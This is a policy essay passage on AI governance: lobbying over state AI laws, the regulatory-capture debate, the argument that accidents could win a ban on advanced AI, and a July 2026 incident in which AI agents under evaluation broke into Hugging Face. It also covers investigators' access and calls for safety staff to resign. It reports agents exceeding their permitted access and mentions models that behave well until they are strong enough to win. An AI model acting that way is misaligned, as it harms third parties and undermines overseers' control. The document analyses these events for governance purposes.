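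*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the "constitution" as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Whereas the Swiss government had used strict animal-protection laws as an argument against abolishing factory farms, the US government used unenforceable promises made on the day it announced them.

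The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws. It also shows how far expectations have moved, since an administration that opposes new AI rules asked for outside audits and board oversight as a minimum. If Congress writes a law, these six companies will find it harder to object to audits. But even if the four layers were compulsory, each company could still build as fast as it liked.

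### Which companies fought, and what they paid

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic criticised the bill at first, but said after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version of the RAISE Act, after Hochul had removed the ban on risky releases. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

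Campaign money has mostly come from opponents of strict state laws. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The early commitments against strict rules total about eight times Anthropic's donation.

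Like the pork producers' lawsuits, this spending suggests that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz did not expect to gain from strict laws. We can infer less from Anthropic's support, because the laws it backed mostly required what it was already doing.

### Is safety a bid for regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing capture by spreading fear. Other critics think that warnings of extinction serve as advertising by making AI seem impressive, or that they distract people from more ordinary harms.

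In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 per cent or more. Two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning the public. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. Others were willing to give up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

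Alexander's second argument is that the executives held these views before they had companies to protect. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race and hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body, and recalls that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander adds that such a plot would be a foolish way to make money.

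This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence about motives for supporting the laws, because someone can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit their company. California's egg farmers ended up defending the rules they had paid to meet, and this didn't require a secret plan. Similarly, a company that already publishes a framework and employs people to test its models will find SB 53 cheaper to obey than a newcomer would.

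The laws are evidence against the stronger charge of regulatory capture. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they exempt the small competitors that capture is supposed to exclude. No company needs a licence to build a model, and complying costs very little compared with training one. The charge would be more plausible against a future licensing system. But because the present laws are so cheap to obey, a company's support for them is also weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit on its growth.

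### Rules that could stop a model

Laws now require disclosure, reporting and audits that began as company policy, and the legal requirements are stricter. But California's governor vetoed a bill containing a version of the promise to pause, New York's governor had a version removed from another bill, and the company that first made the promise has withdrawn it.

Europe has the closest thing to a legal limit. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This commitment repeats the conditional pause of 2023, and regulators use the code to decide whether a company is obeying the law. Each company still sets its own standard of acceptable risk, though regulators can question it. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but it has had that power only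 since August 2026. Withdrawing a model from the European market also would not stop the company from training a more powerful one elsewhere.

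## The AI accidents of 2026 and the call for safety staff to leave

The AI laws passed so far do not limit how powerful a model a company may train. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue in *AI Survival Stories* that one of the most plausible routes to such a limit is an accident that changes people's minds. If they are right, safety staff who prevent small accidents may also be making a limit less likely. An accident in July 2026 made it possible to test this argument, and by October Yoshua Bengio was asking safety staff to quit.

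### How an accident could lead to a ban

The three philosophers describe four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research needed to get there. If neither happens, an extremely powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people might detect and disable every system that tried to.

A ban faces three obstacles. People do not agree that AI threatens human survival, companies and governments expect to gain from building it, and anyone who stops alone leaves the race to their rivals. An accident could persuade people of the danger. It could also help rivals cooperate by giving them something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on whatever ability caused the accident.

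In the paper's main example, a company builds a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, the public stays calm and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past that technology and destroys humanity. Without the safety technology, the first system would have destroyed the city, but governments might then have banned the research in time.

Cappelen and Hawthorne also wrote the paper about the rock climber, with a different co-author. In that paper, an early failure is better because a weaker AI does less damage, whereas in this one the benefit comes from how people respond to the failure.

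A simple calculation explains the argument's appeal. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people and a later catastrophe would kill all 8 billion. If the accident raises the chance of a ban by *q*, and a ban lowers the chance of the catastrophe by *r*, the accident saves more lives than it costs whenever

*q* × *r* > 10,000 / 8,000,000,000, or about 1 in 800,000

An accident that made a ban one percentage point more likely would pass this test if the ban made the catastrophe 0.0125 percentage points less likely. Almost any accident would pass, which is a reason to distrust the test. The same calculation would also justify causing an accident on purpose. It also depends on accidents making a ban more likely, but a frightened government might instead take over the technology and build it faster.

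Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should stop preventing accidents, because preventing a particular one avoids the direct harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban. They want more effort to go into using accidents or near misses to get laws passed. They think campaigners should blame the whole industry for an accident instead of one careless company. Campaigners may also have reason to prefer liability, which makes companies pay for damage afterwards, to licensing, which tries to prevent it.

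An accident works as a warning only if it is large enough to persuade people, and if they can see that AI caused it and that a small repair would not have prevented it. But an accident large enough to persuade everybody is less likely to happen and may come too late.

Accidents and deaths have turned societies against some technologies but not others. The Hindenburg disaster ended travel by airship. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 hurt nobody but badly damaged nuclear power in the United States, although orders for new reactors had already collapsed. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most polluting machines. Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their successful examples has held back a technology for anywhere near the thousands of years they want a ban to last.

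### Is it wrong to let accidents happen?

Sterri and Skjelbred object that a strategy that makes serious harm much more likely needs a strong moral defence, which the paper doesn't offer. The harm would be real, but the ban it is meant to bring about might never come and might not have been necessary.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say their proposal doesn't support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. Someone allows harm in that sense if, for example, they are ordinarily expected to help and know they could have prevented it.

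This reply defends a campaigner who waits for accidents and then makes use of them, but not a safety researcher who holds back, because preventing harm is the researcher's job. The defensible form of accident leveraging therefore gives safety staff no reason to do their work badly, though it might give them a reason to become campaigners.

Sterri and Skjelbred also think that people who did nothing to prevent an accident would find it hard to campaign convincingly about it. Their practical doubts are that companies may explain away a small accident, and that a dangerous model may behave well until it is powerful enough to win.

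### Using anger about jobs instead

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs to build support for a ban on more powerful AI systems. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, trade unions and small businesses might demand one, even if they had never thought about human extinction. Companies could not dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. Sterri and Skjelbred also consider this strategy less objectionable than letting accidents happen, because most people accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice.

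The plan depends on a sudden shock. If jobs disappear slowly, new ones appear, governments calm people with small concessions, and workers who lose out may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation at first, and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as job protections or a universal basic income. Abolitionists make the same argument against bigger cages for farm animals.

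They acknowledge serious risks. Skilled people who lose their jobs might use AI to do harm. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, which would make an international agreement harder to reach, and tension between countries could make nuclear war more likely. Some members of the movement would have to speed up automation while others organised the people it hurt. The plan might collapse if the public found out.

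Dangerous AI could also arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors won't pay for very powerful models unless earlier ones make money, so automation should come first. The events of July 2026 count against this, because the agents that caused the trouble were being tested inside OpenAI and had not replaced any workers.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anger about jobs would produce a lasting ban. They know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in a whole field. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law passed partly because of worries about automation, but that is a small victory. Unrest in one country also has little effect on policy in another, and a country that kept developing AI would gain an economic lead. The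 more businesses rely on AI, the harder it becomes to remove, though Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether this would outweigh the extra public support for a ban.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Two came from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August, the same week as OpenAI's own technical report.

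The break-in had two of the three features of a good warning. AI had clearly caused it, and the researchers said that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. But it was small, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

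*AI Survival Stories* quotes a 2024 interview in which Amodei said "we don't have an emergency", only "a line on a graph" that a few people believed in. In September 2026 he gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. He thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage within 6 to 12 months. He also warned against treating the break-in as one company's failure, and said that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. His response is close to what accident leveraging recommends, although he wants slower progress rather than a ban.

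The prediction that companies would explain away a small accident was only partly right. The dismissal came mainly from David Sacks, the Trump adviser, who told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Constantin reports Sacks's view that companies worried about their own speed can slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks wants to discipline them through product liability rather than a system of government approval.

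Sacks and the philosophers therefore lean towards the same kind of law for opposite reasons. He wants to avoid a regulator that can delay products, while they want to avoid one that prevents all the warnings. The break-in also shows a weakness in liability. A company that pays only for the damage it does will pay very little for an incident that does very little damage, however alarming the behaviour behind it.

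### Calls, lawsuits and limits

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it can force a company to do |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees ask the US government to help develop ways to pace AI | Nothing |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and adds monitoring | Nothing beyond what OpenAI decides |
| 26 August | The outside investigators publish their findings | Nothing |
| September | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises outside evaluators access to Anthropic | Nothing, though Anthropic could embarrass itself by breaking the promise |
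| 23 September | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face brief the UN Security Council | Nothing |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Nothing, since it has no penalties |
| November | Amodei outlines a federal law | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Whatever a court eventually orders |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the EU plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible fines or limits on sales in Europe |

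In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees asked for an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI research done by AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and notes that the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The number of signatories later reached 1,171.

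At the Security Council, Amodei asked governments to agree on common standards for testing models and ways to verify what the models can do. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were telling the world they could not be left to prevent a disaster by themselves. The United States disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global rules (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*).

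Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, such as some bank supervisors have at the banks they oversee. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors may be illegal. The last step would be to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

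In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. It suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. That is much shorter than the one-year delay in Gan's model, though the waits would add up if companies built several such models.

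Amodei still rejects a general pause as impractical and undesirable. Even so, Terry (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

By early December, the break-in had not led to any new legal limit on what companies may build. Only the lawsuit and the planned investigations could force a company to act, and both rely on existing laws. The Los Angeles Times reports that California accuses OpenAI of having inadequate safeguards, which made the attack foreseeable. In Europe, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only weeks after the break-in.

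Where legislators had already passed modest rules, officials could enforce them when an accident happened. The US Congress had passed no comparable law, and the federal response was a voluntary accord. An accident may therefore help people who want limits more if milder laws are already in place.

### What the break-in can prove

Much of what followed the break-in had begun before it. In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that people worried about AI had long asked only for modest measures, such as transparency laws, because nothing more seemed possible. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he now called for compulsory tests for several dangers, including loss of control, and said that stricter rules might be needed later.

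The break-in, then, might explain why Amodei moved from compulsory testing in June to slower progress in September. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which would have worried him even without an accident. The employees' statement gives only that reason and doesn't mention the break-in. A caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) connected the two, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also describes the Security Council briefing alongside warnings that AI could soon improve itself.

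Other sceptics thought such warnings might be business strategy. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out in June that Anthropic had called for a pause days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. The break-in gave people a reason for concern that didn't depend on trusting the company, though it doesn't settle whether the sceptics were right about Anthropic's motives.

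In the same few months, OpenAI released Astra, safety researchers publicly resigned from Anthropic, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale says candidates in that election campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Those worries are closer to what Sterri and Skjelbred had in mind than to a break-in at a technology company. If Congress passes a strict law in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of these events led to it.

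Five months is also too short to call the warning a failure. Minnesota did not abolish the death penalty until five years after a sheriff botched the hanging of William Williams. Opinion polls that asked the same questions before and after July would help in judging the warning's effect. Records of legislators' debates could also show whether supporters of new rules relied on the break-in.

The episode is better evidence on the narrower question of whether safety work hides warnings, because here it helped produce one. The agents misbehaved during an evaluation, and outside safety researchers supplied much of the public evidence about what the agents had done and why. Preventing accidents gives the public fewer warnings, but investigating them, which is also safety work, tells the public more about what went wrong. The investigators also had authority because they had spent years trying to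 prevent such accidents, which supports Sterri and Skjelbred's point about credibility.

They still depended on OpenAI for access. METR has since asked for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough investigation would require complete records of what the agents did, interviews with staff and permission to run the same models again. Investigators would also need to search the training data and, ideally, test how a model behaves when trained without some of it. METR suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. Without such access, only the people who work at a company can learn from an accident there.

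### Why some safety staff left

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic was partly lucky to avoid an incident as bad as OpenAI's. He thinks even holding progress at its present speed could be a success.

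Benton believes that slowing down is technically within reach but that the political will is missing. The public can't demand limits on work it can't see, and a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He therefore wants companies to report accidents and near misses, publish more about how fast their models are improving, and let outsiders check their safety policies against a minimum standard. He did not ask his former colleagues to leave too.

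Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. In a passage from *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon describes "this atmosphere of almost resignation" among people who stayed. They had accepted that the race would go on, so they tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought everything might spiral out of control.

Bengio wrote in his appeal of 8 October that safety work at the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, since it sometimes conflicted with getting the next model ready to ship. He doubted that governments would regulate in time, although the companies were asking them to. He also wrote that for years he had told himself the risks were remote and other people would deal with them, because he wanted to continue the work he loved.

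Bengio offered an alternative in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 that is trying to build AI that won't deceive people and will obey safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he said it now needed time and people. He was therefore recruiting as well as warning, which gives him an interest in whether safety staff leave but doesn't make him wrong.

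### The case for staying

Bengio himself grants one of the best reasons to stay, that employees have far more information and resources than the public. A researcher inside a company can study a model before anyone outside knows it exists, and object before the company releases it.

Amodei adds that a careful company can change its rivals. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. On this view, Anthropic makes AI safer overall than it would be without the company. But Amodei admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Anthropic's rivals have copied its bad habits too. All three leading companies added clauses that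 let them do less if their competitors did less.

Benton says that many safety researchers feel trapped, because if they quit, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. Whether the risk of a worse replacement is a good reason to stay depends on what the replacement would be worse at. If a new hire keeps products moving just as fast but prevents only 60 per cent as many failures as the researcher who quit, the company loses 40 per cent of that researcher's safety benefit without slowing down. If the company can't find a replacement and has to postpone a release, quitting has the effect Bengio hopes for.

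One resignation is more likely to have the first result, because a rich company can usually fill one post. If most of a safety team left at once, the company might be unable to replace them, and it could then delay its models or release them with less testing. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work in August suggests that safety tests can sometimes delay a model, but the tests need staff to run them. Scott Alexander worries that a campaign of resignations would leave the companies caring less about safety, and his worry applies most strongly when most of a team leaves at once.

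The comparison also has to include what people do after they leave. Someone who would otherwise look for faults in Anthropic's models may achieve more by joining METR and checking several companies' models, or less by writing articles that few people read.

### Legitimation or usefulness?

The argument about resigning is mostly about whether safety work inside the companies is useful, and much less about whether that work makes building dangerous AI seem acceptable.

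| Claim | What it concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents removes the warnings that could win a ban (Cappelen and colleagues) | Legitimation | Strict limits that came without an accident, or serious accidents that led to none |
| Company safety work does not slow the race enough (Bengio) | Usefulness | Long delays that safety staff brought about |
| Less careful people would replace those who quit (a fear Benton reports) | Usefulness | Teams that found equally careful replacements |
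| Careful companies lead their rivals to copy them (Amodei) | Usefulness | Rivals that copied the practice in name only |
| A reputation for responsible practices attracts staff and customers (Amodei) | Legitimation | Staff and customers who would have come anyway |

Amodei uses the last claim to defend Anthropic, but it also describes what critics fear. If talented people join a company because they think it is responsible, its safety work helps it build more powerful models. Benton's complaint that outsiders can't see the danger also comes close to the legitimation argument. In his account, though, secrecy keeps the public calm, and better safety work would not necessarily do the same.

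The distinction affects what a worried employee should do. If the problem is that safety staff have too little power, the company or a new law could give them more. If the problem is that their presence makes the company acceptable to the public, doing the job well makes things worse, and only leaving or speaking out would help. Nobody has measured how much a safety team improves a company's public reputation, or whether that reputation makes voters less willing to support a ban.

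Evaluators who work inside a company but for another employer avoid part of this dilemma. They can see what employees see, and the company doesn't pay their salaries or decide their promotions. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and Amodei's proposed law would require other companies to do the same. A company could still advertise their presence, so they would need to be free to publish bad news. For now, they also depend on an invitation that the company can withdraw.
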